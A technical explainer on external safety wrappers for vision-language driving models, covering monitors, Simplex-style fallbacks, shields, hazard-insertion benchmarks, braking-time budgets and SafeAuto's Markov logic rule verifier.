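# External safety wrappers for vision-language models in autonomous driving

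## What a driving model produces and where a wrapper can sit

An external safety wrapper is software that runs alongside a driving model and checks or changes its inputs or outputs while the car is moving. The driving model may be a vision-language model, a neural network that takes images and text and answers in text, or a vision-language-action model, which also outputs motion. Engineers began adapting these networks to driving around 2023, hoping that general knowledge would help in rare, messy situations where hand-written rules fail. The models still make mistakes that cause accidents. Further training is one remedy. A wrapper instead leaves the model's weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and aims to stop mistakes before they affect the car's motion. It usually has a monitor, which decides whether something is wrong, and an intervention, which is the response to the monitor's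 alarm.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) surveys the designs now in use. A typical model takes images from six to eight cameras around the car, often with distance measurements from a laser scanner. It also takes the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle, and a written route instruction such as "turn left at the next junction". Some models have another text input for remarks about the scene.

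The output comes in three kinds:

- Text. The model answers a question about the scene or names a manoeuvre: stop, slow down, turn left.
- A trajectory. The model gives a list of waypoints, each a pair of coordinates (x, y) that the car should reach at a set moment in the next few seconds. Some models give a speed and a curvature over time instead.
- Control commands. The model gives a steering angle, a throttle value and a brake value for the present instant.

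Every car needs control commands, so a model that outputs only text or waypoints relies on other software to produce them. LMDrive, an open-source driving model from 2024, predicts waypoints, and a conventional controller turns them into steering and throttle. Hu and colleagues also describe "dual-system" designs, in which a slow vision-language model gives general guidance and a separate fast planner works out the motion.

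The type of output a model produces limits what a wrapper can check. "Turn left" is easy to compare with a traffic rule, but it specifies no speed or distance, so a car can carry it out safely or dangerously. Waypoints specify the geometry of the path. A wrapper can tell almost nothing from a throttle value of 0.5 unless it also has the car's speed and the positions of nearby road users.

### One left turn, four places to act

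*Causal Scene Narration* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a left turn as its example. The car is 20 m from a junction, doing 25 km/h, with a sedan 12 m ahead. The light is red, and a pedestrian 5 m away is crossing from the right. LMDrive's standard text gives an instruction to turn left and a separate notice to watch out for pedestrians, without connecting the pedestrian to the turn.

A wrapper can act on this input text before the model has proposed anything. Li and colleagues' software scores each nearby road user by distance, movement and position relative to the turn. It applies a multiplier of 2.5 to 3 to road users on the side that the turn will cross and 0.4 to 0.5 to those elsewhere. It then adds the most urgent ones to the instruction with linking words, telling the model to turn left *but* yield to the pedestrian *before* turning. In the CARLA driving simulator, this raised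 LMDrive's driving score (the share of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for infractions) from 32.54 to 42.67. The same facts without the linking words raised it to 38.71, so most of the gain came from the added information. The positions came from the simulator's internal records, which no real car has, but the score still improved when the researchers added artificial errors to them.

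Suppose the model still answers "turn left". The wrapper can now check that manoeuvre using a set of predicates, which are true-or-false statements about the scene or the action, such as "the light is red" or "a pedestrian is crossing in front". If either of these is true, one rule allows only stopping or slowing down. "Turn left" breaks that rule, so the wrapper can substitute "stop" or ask the model again. *GuardAD* (Zhang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) asks again and includes the violated rule in the new prompt, whereas the earlier SafeAuto corrects decisions with a fixed list of traffic rules.

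If the model produces waypoints, the wrapper can check the trajectory. The obvious test is whether the car and the pedestrian would be in the same spot at the same time. Li and colleagues tried a different one, aimed at models that misread the route. Before the car enters the junction, their monitor takes the last waypoint and computes its bearing,

θ = arctan(x / y),

where x is the sideways offset (negative to the left) and y the distance ahead. After an instruction to turn left, θ must be below −20°. A final waypoint 10 m ahead and 5 m to the left gives about −27° and passes. One only 2 m to the left gives about −11° and raises an alarm. The test would catch a car that drives straight on when its route says left, but it would happily pass a well-shaped left turn through the pedestrian. Each check covers the error its designer had in mind.

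The last place a wrapper can sit is at the control command, where it can cap the steering, apply the brake, or hand control to a simpler, more cautious fallback controller. In Li and colleagues' system, the fallback is CARLA's own rule-based traffic software, which takes over for at least a second at 40% lower speed. Their wrapper also caps steering and throttle at all times, even when no alarm has fired, and the caps turned out to matter more than the handover. Combined with the rewritten text on a version of LMDrive with extra training, the wrapper lowered the driving score from 40.45 to 35.74, so safety measures in different places can apparently interfere with each other. Li and colleagues explain that the better-informed model steered harder to avoid hazards and the cap cut the swerve short. The evidence for this is indirect but reasonable, since the alarm conditions never fired in the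 96 runs they logged, which leaves the caps as the only active part of the wrapper.

### What "model-agnostic" means, and where it stops

A wrapper is model-agnostic if an engineer can use it with different driving models without access to their weights, provided the input and output formats match, which is a significant restriction.

| Place | What the driving model must offer | Models that do not fit |
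|---|---|---|
| Input text | An input for ordinary sentences | Models that take only fixed command codes |
| Proposed manoeuvre, with re-prompting | A named manoeuvre, and an input for ordinary sentences | Models that give only waypoints or controls, or take only fixed codes |
| Trajectory | Waypoints, or a path that converts to them | Models that give only text or instantaneous controls |
| Control command or handover | Nothing beyond a command to the car | None, if other software supplies the missing steps |

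A wrapper that acts later works with more models, but it has less time to intervene and less information about the model's plan.

Zhang and colleagues call GuardAD model-agnostic and criticize SafeAuto for being tied to one underlying model. But GuardAD's re-prompting works only with models that accept free text, which limits the choice of model. Li and colleagues looked for an open-source model that accepted free text, ran in CARLA with the car acting on its output, and had public training code. They found only LMDrive, and several alternatives took fixed command tokens instead of free text.

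A model that accepts text may also fail to make good use of it. Li and colleagues gave LMDrive the same scene information in the formats that two other driving models, DriveVLM and DriveLM, use for their own reasoning. When written out in full, those formats cut the driving score from 32.54 to 8.43 and 5.63. LMDrive had been trained on plain commands, and the formats' labelled fields and question chains were too different from them. A wrapper that composes prompts therefore needs to be tested on every model, regardless of how its designers describe it.

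The phrase "vision-language model as a safety layer" can mislead because the literature uses it for two opposite arrangements. In one, the vision-language model drives and something else checks it. In the other, the vision-language model checks another driving system, for instance by reporting from the camera image that a planned path runs through a flooded road. A driving model that overlooks a pedestrian proposes a dangerous turn. If a monitor overlooks the pedestrian, it fails to block another system's dangerous turn, and if it reports a pedestrian who is not there, it stops the car unnecessarily. How well a model monitors is therefore a poor guide to whether it needs a monitor when it drives. A system can also combine the two arrangements. GuardAD, for example, wraps a vision-language model and uses another language model, GPT-4o, to word its corrections.

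### Where the idea comes from

Control engineers had been wrapping untrusted software for decades before language models were used in cars. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe Simplex, which they designed to let factories and defence systems replace control software without shutting down. New software runs next to a trusted safety unit and can reach the machinery only through it. In their demonstration, a personal computer balanced an upside-down pendulum while audience members rewrote the controller and added any bugs they liked. The bugs could not make the control worse than the trusted version. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares this arrangement to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

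*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with sorting. The system runs a fast sorting program that nobody can prove correct, checks that its output is in order, and falls back on a slow but proven program if the output is wrong or late. Control is harder because there is often no way to tell whether a steering command is "correct". Simplex therefore uses an easier check, rejecting any command that might take the system outside the margin where it stays stable. Sha's real example is the Boeing 777, whose elaborate normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a simpler one, based on the 747's control laws, can handle. The set of states or actions that a wrapper accepts in this way is its safety envelope.

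Simplex usually needs a fallback controller that engineers have verified in advance. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this requirement by checking safety at run time, without looking inside the main controller or the fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a 2026 research agenda, still builds on a verified fallback. The driving wrapper of Li and colleagues uses the Simplex structure but has no proof of safety, and they call the wrapper a heuristic filter.

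Shields come from the mathematical verification of hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) starts from a traffic-light controller too complicated to verify. It specifies a few properties that must always hold, such as never showing green to both roads. An algorithm then constructs a small component that corrects the controller's output when it would violate one of these properties, and otherwise leaves it alone. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applies shields to software that learns by trial and error. The shield can sit before the learner and list the safe actions, or after it and replace an unsafe choice. It must also act early enough to prevent harm. A car heading for a cliff must brake long before the edge, so the shield needs at least a rough model of how the world responds.

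*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposes formal rules for safe distances between cars. The rules aim only to ensure that a car never causes an accident, because a car boxed in on all sides cannot prevent others from hitting it. They apply however the car's software works, so they are well suited to a wrapper.

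All of these older methods are hard to apply to a driving model for the same reason, which is that they rely on accurate information about the surroundings. The traffic-light shield receives a clean signal that an emergency vehicle is coming, but a wrapper on a road has to detect a crossing pedestrian with cameras and other sensors. A proof about the rule does not cover a pedestrian the sensors missed. Li and colleagues add that the older methods check distances and speeds, and have no test for a model that misunderstands its instruction or describes things that are not there.

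### How to judge a wrapper

Three quantities describe any wrapper, wherever it sits: the share of hazards it catches, its rate of false alarms, and the delay it adds. A false alarm is an intervention when the driving model's own output would have been safe.

Because hazards are rare, even an accurate wrapper can raise more false alarms than justified ones. Suppose that 100 decisions in 100,000 are dangerous, and that a wrapper flags 95% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the safe ones. It will raise 95 justified alarms and 999 false ones. Rare hazards are also hard to count in ordinary driving. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a system with a one-in-a-million chance of an accident in each hour has at least a 13% chance of finishing a million hours without any. Testers therefore need accident-prone scenes to measure what a wrapper catches, and routine driving to measure how often it interferes.

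They also have to choose between open-loop and closed-loop tests. In an open-loop test, the model gets recorded scenes, and its decision does not change what happens next. In a closed-loop test, the vehicle acts on the decision and the scene responds. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that recorded data can validate a car's sensing but not its planning, because other road users react to what the car does. They also distrust simulators, because one that predicts accidents well for one way of driving may fail for another. Adding a wrapper changes how the car drives, so a simulator validated without the wrapper may not predict accidents well with it.

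The harm from false alarms is easier to see in closed-loop tests than on recorded scenes, where a needless stop looks like one cautious answer. Li and colleagues also tested a plain emergency brake that fired whenever a collision was less than two seconds away at current speeds. In closed loop, the car stopped and restarted until routes timed out with the vehicle blocked, and the driving score fell from 32.49 to 22.02. The infraction component of the score also got worse.

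Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that a safety check's correct decision can be useless if it arrives too late. In the left turn, the car covers about 7 m every second. Rewriting the input text takes under a millisecond, during which the car moves less than a centimetre. Asking the driving model again requires waiting for another full answer. If that takes half a second, the car travels 3.5 m, with the pedestrian only 5 m away.

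## Specifying which errors the wrapper must catch, and how quickly

A usable requirement specifies the error, the conditions in which it occurs and the time left to act. Ordinary driving records contain little evidence about any of these, because human drivers rarely let an obstacle get close at speed. In *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) searched nuScenes, a widely used set of recorded drives, and found a handful of moments when a moving car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path. Researchers therefore add hazards to real camera images, or remove them, and compare a model's plans with and without the hazard.

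### Putting a pedestrian in the path

*ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reports the most tightly controlled test of this kind. The test used 3,228 scenes from *NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that combines real recordings with a simulator in which other road users do not react to the car. Another 1,045 scenes came from PhysicalAI-AV, NVIDIA's collection of drives. The cars were travelling at between 5 and 40 km/h.

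The researchers rendered three objects into each scene, one at a time: a pedestrian walking across the road, a pedestrian standing in it and a stationary car. They placed each object where the recorded car's front bumper was 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds later. This look-ahead time is τ, and a car that continues as recorded hits the object within τ seconds. Their software draws the object into every edited camera view and past frame, hides any part that should be behind something else, and changes only the pixels of the object and its shadow. An off-the-shelf detector found the object in 99.3% of the front-camera images, so poor rendering is unlikely to explain a failure to react.

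Each model plans twice, once from the original images and once from the edited ones. The researchers then score both plans in the edited scene, S^E. For any measure M, the edit effect is

ΔM = M(y^E; S^E) − M(y^O; S^E),

where y^E is the plan made with the object in view and y^O the plan made without it. The second term matters because a plan can be safe by luck, for instance when the car was about to stop for a junction anyway. Subtracting it leaves only the benefit of having seen the object.

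The main measure is the share of safe plans, which cause no at-fault collision and stay on the drivable surface. PhysicalAI-AV has no maps, so only collisions count there. Contact speed is the car's average speed at impact in scenes where both plans collide, so a model that brakes too late to avoid a collision still scores better if it hits more slowly. Trajectory invariance is the share of scenes in which the two plans are nearly identical, so a high value means the model hardly reacted.

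Four of the six models are vision-language-action models: AutoVLA, ReCogDrive, and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are world-action models, which start from a network that generates video rather than one that handles images and text. The table gives the percentage-point gain in safe plans at the longest look-ahead time, 2.0 seconds.

| Model and scenes | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
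|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 0.90 | 0.96 | 3.26 |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.89 |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.09 | 2.08 | 5.61 |
| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.22 | 0.71 | 2.26 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 8.71 | 17.63 | 28.81 |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 8.36 | 12.33 | 22.43 |
| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 35.12 | 35.69 | 25.65 |
| Alpamayo 2, PhysicalAI-AV | 34.07 | 15.89 | 25.17 |

The first four models gain almost nothing from seeing a pedestrian. When they fail to avoid a collision, they also reduce the contact speed by less than 2 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian in view, 34.9% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 cm on average.

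The Alpamayo models do much better, particularly on PhysicalAI-AV, which resembles their training data. On NAVSIM they received fewer cameras and more widely spaced frames than their usual input, so those two rows may understate their performance. Their best result is from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian at 2.0 seconds, where 62.01% of the plans are still unsafe. At 1.0 second, the same model's gain drops from 35.69 points to 5.07.

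The only unavoidable collisions were at τ = 0.5 s, where even braking at 8 m/s² could not prevent 22% of these collisions on NAVSIM and 28% on PhysicalAI-AV. Excluding those scenes changes the gains by at most 0.2 points.

Theodoridis and colleagues also tried 308 scenes with a real stationary vehicle ahead, editing only the car's reported speed. This edit works for the three models that see a single frame. None produced a safe plan at 1.0 second or less. At 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although gentle braking of 3 m/s² would have been enough.

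The car's speed matters as well as time. A student project at Carnegie Mellon inserted jaywalkers into 144 scenes to test another planner, RAP. RAP planned to stop before the pedestrian in 48.61% of scenes when the car was travelling at 3.0 m/s, but in only 7.64% at 7.5 m/s. A requirement that mentions a pedestrian in the road but not the car's speed could describe either situation.

### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

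The Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan a trajectory, a design that NVIDIA introduced in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) to improve decisions in rare situations. When a pedestrian is in the path, the explanation usually changes to mention the pedestrian and call for slowing or stopping, but in most cases the trajectory then fails to slow enough.

The mismatch is a matter of degree. On PhysicalAI-AV, Alpamayo 1.5 described the pedestrian as standing in the lane in 60% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56%, so the two recognised the hazard about equally often. But by the end of the four-second plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 13.0 km/h slower than in its original plan, and Alpamayo 2 only 7.7 km/h slower. With stationary cars, the failure looks like an ordinary recognition error. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 24%, and Alpamayo 1.5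 mostly proposed to keep its distance from the car, as if it were moving traffic.

Theodoridis and colleagues tested how much the explanation controls the motion by replacing it with an order to come to a full stop immediately. The share of scenes in which Alpamayo 1.5 avoided a collision rose by 6.9 to 15.3 percentage points, depending on the object, but the model still collided in more than half of the scenes. Alpamayo 2's collision-free share changed by at most 2.6 points. A wrapper that corrected only the explanation would therefore fail to prevent most of these collisions.

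Cercola and colleagues looked for the cause in Alpamayo 1.5 and distinguished three possibilities: the network has no internal record of the hazard, it has one but cannot produce a braking trajectory, or it has both but fails to connect them. In paired CARLA scenes, with and without an obstacle, 58.1% of the plans ran into the obstacle's footprint.

Cercola and colleagues tested the first possibility by training a simple classifier on the network's visual features. It detected whether the obstacle was present almost perfectly, scoring 0.998 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. To test the second, they left the model's weights unchanged and, during trajectory generation, penalized driving past a safe stopping point. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of plans that hit its footprint fell to 14.5%. So the information was available and the model could brake.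 They acknowledge that a classifier cannot show that the model uses the information, but the remaining explanation, that the model fails to connect the information to braking, fits the evidence well.

The plan does follow the car's own recent speed. Removing the speed history changed the planned forward motion about ten times as much as blanking the cameras did. In another test, turning a stopped vehicle broadside to the lane raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10.4% to 99.0%, but changed the planned distance by 0.41 m.

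These results are open-loop, and a weak first reaction might still grow into a stop as the car replans. Cercola and colleagues tested this in closed loop by halting a lead vehicle in reconstructions of real drives. In the 24 scenes where the car had to brake to avoid the vehicle, Alpamayo 1.5 slowed by about 2 m/s and hit it in 13. In a similar test with an inserted vehicle, the failures occurred when a deceleration of 0.35 to 1.4 m/s² would still have been enough. Replanning did not correct the weak reactions, at least in simulation, and all the hazards in the study were synthetic.

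A missed hazard and an ignored one produce the same trajectory, and a wrapper can reject that trajectory without knowing the cause. The cause matters after the rejection, because telling the model about a pedestrian might help if it missed the pedestrian, but seems much less likely to help if it had already named them.

The explanation might still serve as an alarm. On a separate set of scenes, Cercola and colleagues found that it flagged 55% of hazards and 15% of ordinary scenes. A detector reading the network's visual features flagged 71% and 11%, and using either signal flagged 87% and 18%. However, adding the explanation to a stronger detector raised detection by 0.9 points and false flags by 16.7 points. The explanation also doesn't give the distance to the hazard, which any braking decision needs.

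### Wrong directions, broken rules and bad images

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, made the opposite edit and erased real pedestrians from 246 NAVSIM scenes in Singapore. They compared the plans that six driving systems, three of them vision-language-action models, made with and without the pedestrians. Because the recorded car was often standing still, they also tested each system with an input speed of 4 or 8 m/s. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person would be. The systems avoided the pedestrian in 15 of these cases (1.9%) when the person was visible, meaning that the plan moved by at least half a metre and gained at least half a metre of clearance.

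This result strengthens the case against the models because the pedestrian is real, so an artificial-looking figure cannot explain it. Erasing a pedestrian can leave traces in the image, but the researchers put those at 5–17% of the measured effect.

Among the clear reactions of SimLingo, a model that learned to drive in a simulator, 32 brought the car closer to the pedestrian and 13 took it further away. Yang and colleagues attribute the moves toward the pedestrian partly to the change from simulated to real images. A monitor that only checks whether the plan has changed would count those 32 cases as responses to the hazard, so it has to measure whether the distance to the pedestrian grew or shrank.

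The evidence on rule violations is thinner. In *ExceptionDrive*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2026) edited 21 types of hazard into 3,181 nuScenes scenes, from pedestrians stepping out to collapsed road surfaces. Seven planners entered the marked danger area in 78% to 92% of the scenes. These rates don't subtract cases where the planner would have entered the same area without the hazard. Only 3.6% of the scenes, about 115, involve signals and rules, and the four planners with published scores by category did roughly as badly there as elsewhere. In these scenes, the danger area can be empty road that the car may not enter because of a red light or someone else's right of way, so an obstacle detector would not catch the error.

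Corrupted images cause less predictable errors. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, applied noise, fog, darkening and brightening to 1,996 recorded clips and ran an earlier Alpamayo model, R1, on them. In 34% of the tests, the model's explanation changed, and its trajectory strayed 5.3 times as far from the clean-image plan as when the explanation stayed the same. The trajectory strayed no further when the wording changed more. A wrapper on the road can't use a changed explanation as an alarm, because it has only the corrupted image and no clean one to compare it with.

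A model can tolerate more noise in one driving situation than it does on average, yet make severe errors there more often when its explanation changes. Averaged over all clips, the model's error stayed within 15% of normal up to a noise level of 50. At traffic signals it stayed within that limit up to 70, the highest level tested, though this threshold is statistically uncertain. But when the explanation changed at signals, 11.8% of the resulting errors fell into the two most severe bands, compared with 2.9% for ordinary lane keeping. Severity here means distance from the clean-image plan, which is only a stand-in for the harm a crash would do. Still, a specification with a single noise limit for all driving would hide this difference.

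Deliberate changes to the input can do more harm than bad weather. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports attacks on an Alpamayo model that succeeded in up to 89% of attempts against its reasoning and up to 72% of attempts against its trajectory, and that raised collision rates in closed-loop simulation.

### The evidence each error calls for

A wrapper can catch an error only if it receives information that reveals it.

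| Error | Evidence the wrapper needs | What will not do | Observed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard missed | The object's position and motion, from a detector outside the driving model, plus the planned path | The model's own account of the scene | Theodoridis and colleagues, for stationary cars |
| Hazard recognised but ignored | The planned speed and stopping point, compared with the distance to the object | An explanation that mentions the hazard | Cercola and colleagues |
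| Rule broken | The state of the signal, the stop line and who has right of way | An obstacle detector alone | Luo and colleagues |
| Wrong direction | Whether clearance to the object's predicted position grows or shrinks; for turns, the route instruction | The size of the change in the plan | Yang and colleagues |
| Manipulated or degraded input | A sensor that the same disturbance does not affect, or a test of image quality | A second look at the same image | Priyadershi and Frtunikj |

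The first two rows cover the best-documented failures and require nearly the same equipment, since one geometric check on the trajectory, fed by an independent detector, can catch both. The "position and motion" used in that check must include whether a vehicle ahead has stopped. Cercola and colleagues tried to trigger braking automatically from the driving model's own visual features. In the reconstructed drives, even after they refitted the trigger to the new images, it distinguished vehicles from empty road more reliably than stopped vehicles from moving ones. A wrapper with that weakness would brake for normal traffic.

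Motion matters for pedestrians too. In ReactBench-AD, a pedestrian who will be in front of the car in 1.5 seconds is still 2.1 m from the point where they would meet. A monitor that checks only for objects already on the path may not detect the pedestrian until most of the available time has gone.

The requirement in the last row is the hardest to meet. If the monitor and the driving model share a camera, fog on the lens can obscure the view for both, and their agreement is then no evidence that either is correct.

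### How long the wrapper has

Suppose that a stationary object lies on the path and that the car, at a constant speed v, would reach it after τ seconds. The object is then vτ away. If braking begins after t seconds, the car has already covered vt, and at a constant deceleration a it needs a further v²/(2a) to stop. It stops in time if

vt + v²/(2a) ≤ vτ.

Dividing by v gives the latest moment at which braking can begin:

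t = τ − v/(2a).

At 30 km/h, or 8.33 m/s, with τ = 1.5 s and braking of 8 m/s², the object is 12.5 m away and the car needs 4.3 m to stop. The term v/(2a) comes to 0.52 s, which leaves about 0.98 s. Detection, decision and actuation all have to fit into that time, including the delay before the brakes reach full force. The same calculation gives these budgets, in seconds, for other speeds:

| τ | 20 km/h | 30 km/h | 40 km/h |
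|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 0.15 | none | none |
| 1.0 s | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| 1.5 s | 1.15 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| 2.0 s | 1.65 | 1.48 | 1.31 |

The budget runs out only in the top row, which matches the finding that unavoidable collisions in ReactBench-AD occur only at τ = 0.5 s.

These figures are on the high side. Braking at 8 m/s² is a common estimate for a passenger car on a dry road, but on a surface that allows only 4 m/s², the 0.98 s falls to 0.46 s. Stopping one metre short of the object, instead of touching it, removes another 0.12 s at 30 km/h. The formula also assumes the object was visible from the start.

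Even small delays past the deadline lead to substantial impact speeds. If braking begins δ seconds too late, the car hits the object at a speed of √(2avδ). In the 30 km/h example, the impact speed is about 13 km/h after a delay of a tenth of a second and about 21 km/h after a quarter of a second. A wrapper that is fast on average but occasionally slow can therefore fail badly, so the requirement should limit its slowest responses as well as its typical ones.

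Two common design choices use up the available time quickly. One is to wait for a second camera frame before raising an alarm, to avoid reacting to a flicker. This takes a tenth of the 0.98 s with frames 0.1 s apart, as in PhysicalAI-AV, and half of it with NAVSIM's spacing of 0.5 s. The other is to query the driving model again. In the tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.30 s for one round of planning, and the car in the example reaches the object after 1.5 s. Unless the model is much faster, the wrapper has to start braking before querying it.

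However, a wrapper that intervenes at the first weak plan will sometimes interrupt a stop that the driving model was about to make on its own. Waiting until just before t avoids some of these false alarms, but it requires harder braking and leaves no room for error.

### Writing it down

For the example, a requirement might be that the wrapper must have the car braking at 8 m/s² within 0.98 s of an object becoming visible, unless the driving model is already stopping in time. This would apply when the object is a stationary pedestrian or vehicle on the planned path, the car is travelling at no more than 30 km/h on a dry road, and the object becomes visible at least 1.5 s before contact would occur. A tester can set each of these conditions.

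It still needs a catch rate, and here the driving model's own failure rate matters less than one might expect. Suppose that at most 1 in 100 such encounters may end in a collision. If 62% of the model's plans are unsafe, as in Alpamayo 1.5's best case, the wrapper must catch 98.4% of them. ReCogDrive, with about 99% of its plans unsafe in the NAVSIM version of the test, would need a wrapper that catches 99.0%. Choosing the better driving model relaxes the requirement by barely half a point. (The calculation treats an unsafe plan as a certain collision, which is pessimistic, since the model can replan.)

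To show with 95% confidence that a wrapper meets the 98.4% figure, testers need about 185 independent scenes with unsafe plans, and the wrapper must catch every unsafe plan. They can check the false-alarm limit on scenes with the same objects in harmless positions. Theodoridis and colleagues made thousands of such scenes, with the object about 4 m to the side of the path, when they fine-tuned ReCogDrive to brake.

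The numbers should also come from where the car will drive. Yang and colleagues measured five planners in Boston and then in Singapore. Ranked by how far they plan to drive, the planners stayed in largely the same order, but only 60% of the individual measurements fell within the range predicted from the Boston data.

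## Checking a proposed manoeuvre against traffic rules

When a driving model answers "keep going" or "turn left" instead of giving a path, a wrapper can still check whether the situation allows that manoeuvre. The usual monitor detects the road users and signals, describes them with predicates, looks up the rules that apply, weighs conflicting evidence, and compares the result with the proposed manoeuvre. An engineer can trace every alarm back to a written rule, but the monitor covers only what its predicates and rules describe.

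### From an image to a rule

Suppose a cyclist is riding towards the car while the driving model proposes to keep going. An object detector finds the cyclist in the image, and other software estimates the cyclist's position and direction of travel. Thresholds then turn these measurements into predicates. A builder might count the cyclist as "in front" within 2 m of the car's centre line, and as "approaching" if the distance has shrunk by half a metre since the last frame.

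These thresholds affect which rules apply. A cyclist 2.1 m to the side is no longer "in front", so a rule about cyclists in front will not apply. The conversion also discards information. A cyclist approaching from 8 m away and one approaching from 40 m away make the same predicate true, unless the builder adds another predicate for distance.

GuardAD has four categories of predicate:

- Action predicates describe what the driving model proposes, such as "decelerate".
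- Environment predicates describe lights and signs, such as "solid red light".
- Target-existence predicates record whether a road user is in a certain region, such as "vehicle in the front-left region".
- Target-motion predicates record how that road user is moving, such as "bicycle in front, moving away".

A rule links predicates to a constraint on the car. For the cyclist, Zhang, Yue and colleagues write

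Front_Center_Bicycle_Approach(cyclist) ⇒ Decelerate(car) ∨ Stop(car),

where ∨ means "or". They describe their rules as Horn-style. A Horn rule, a standard form in logic programming, has conditions joined by "and" on the left and a single conclusion on the right, so a computer can apply it quickly. "Decelerate or stop" is really two conclusions, but GuardAD treats it as one constraint. The constraints whose conditions hold in the current frame make up the safety state for that frame.

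Traffic law is rarely written in a form that a monitor can check. German law, for example, forbids drivers to endanger anyone coming up behind them when they pull out to overtake. Someone has to decide which distances and speeds count as endangering before a monitor can apply this rule.

### Weighing rules with a Markov logic network

A plain list of rules is not enough, because a detector may report a cyclist in one frame and miss them in the next, and two rules may call for different manoeuvres. A Markov logic network, which Richardson and Domingos introduced in 2006, deals with both problems by giving each rule a weight, so that breaking a rule makes a situation less probable instead of impossible.

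The network considers every possible "world", meaning every way of assigning true or false to all the predicates. The probability of a world X is

P(X) = (1/Z) exp( Σ w_f n_f(X) ).

The sum is over all the rules. For each rule f, w_f is its weight and n_f(X) is the number of cases in which it holds in that world. A rule about cyclists, for instance, has one case for each cyclist. Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The model is called log-linear because the logarithm of the probability is a weighted sum plus a constant.

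If two worlds are identical except that a rule with weight w holds in one more case in the first, the first is e^w times as probable as the second. A weight of 0 makes no difference, a weight of 0.8 makes the first world 2.2 times as probable, and a weight of 3 makes it 20 times as probable. As the weight grows without limit, the rule becomes absolute.

A monitor already has the values of some predicates from its sensors, so it fixes those values and compares the probabilities of only the worlds that agree with them.

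### SafeAuto's rule verifier

*SafeAuto* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a Markov logic network to check the manoeuvres proposed by a driving model, which it also retrains. The network's observed predicates cover the model's proposal, the lights, signs and lane lines, and the car's recent motion. The network uses these to infer the unobserved predicates, which represent the manoeuvre the car should make.

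One version is for BDD-X, a set of driving videos with written descriptions of what the car does. Another is for DriveLM, a set of driving questions based on nuScenes that shares its name with a driving model. The BDD-X version has 16 manoeuvres, 20 environmental predicates and 35 rules. Only 10 of the rules express traffic law, while 16 favour the manoeuvre the driving model proposed and 9 relate the next manoeuvre to the car's recent motion.

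Suppose that the light is red, the car has been holding its speed and the driving model proposes to accelerate. Three of the published rules matter here, with weights invented for this example:

- At a red light, do not accelerate, pass on the left or yield (weight 3).
- If the driving model proposes to accelerate, accelerate (weight 1).
- If the car has been holding its speed, hold it or accelerate (weight 0.5).

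The table compares four possible manoeuvres.

| Manoeuvre | Rules that hold | Total weight | exp(total) | Probability among the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | Proposal, recent motion | 1.5 | 4.5 | 5.8% |
| Hold speed | Red light, recent motion | 3.5 | 33.1 | 42.6% |
| Slow down | Red light | 3.0 | 20.1 | 25.8% |
| Stop | Red light | 3.0 | 20.1 | 25.8% |

The network correctly rejects "accelerate", but it selects driving through the red light at a steady speed as the replacement, because the red-light rule bans acceleration without requiring a stop. In this example, holding speed ranks above stopping for any positive weight on the third rule. If the driving model had proposed holding its speed, the check would not have flagged it.

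The DriveLM version has the same gap. It chooses among twelve actions, each combining one of four speeds with one of three directions, and its red-light rule bans only "fast". It has a predicate for stop signs, but no rule uses it. Two of its rules count against stopping next to a zigzag line. In Singapore, where part of the nuScenes footage was recorded, these lines mark the approach to a pedestrian crossing, but the verifier has no predicate for pedestrians.

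Some of these gaps may come from how the researchers wrote the rules. They had GPT-4o extract instructions from the California Driver Handbook in the form "when… you should… unless…" and then translate them into logic. Their sample passage, on double yellow lines, has several exceptions, including one for roadworks, but the final rule lists have no exceptions. California lets drivers turn right on red after stopping, but the red-light rule would count against this legal turn because the driver has to accelerate to make it. Someone who knows the local law should review a list like this before it is used in a car.

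#### Learning the weights and making the check

The researchers choose the weights that make the correct manoeuvres most probable, given the observed predicates. Training raises a rule's weight if the rule holds more often in the data than the current weights predict. The data combine real drives with simulated sets of predicates for rare or dangerous situations, and a penalty limits how heavily the network relies on common cases such as driving straight ahead.

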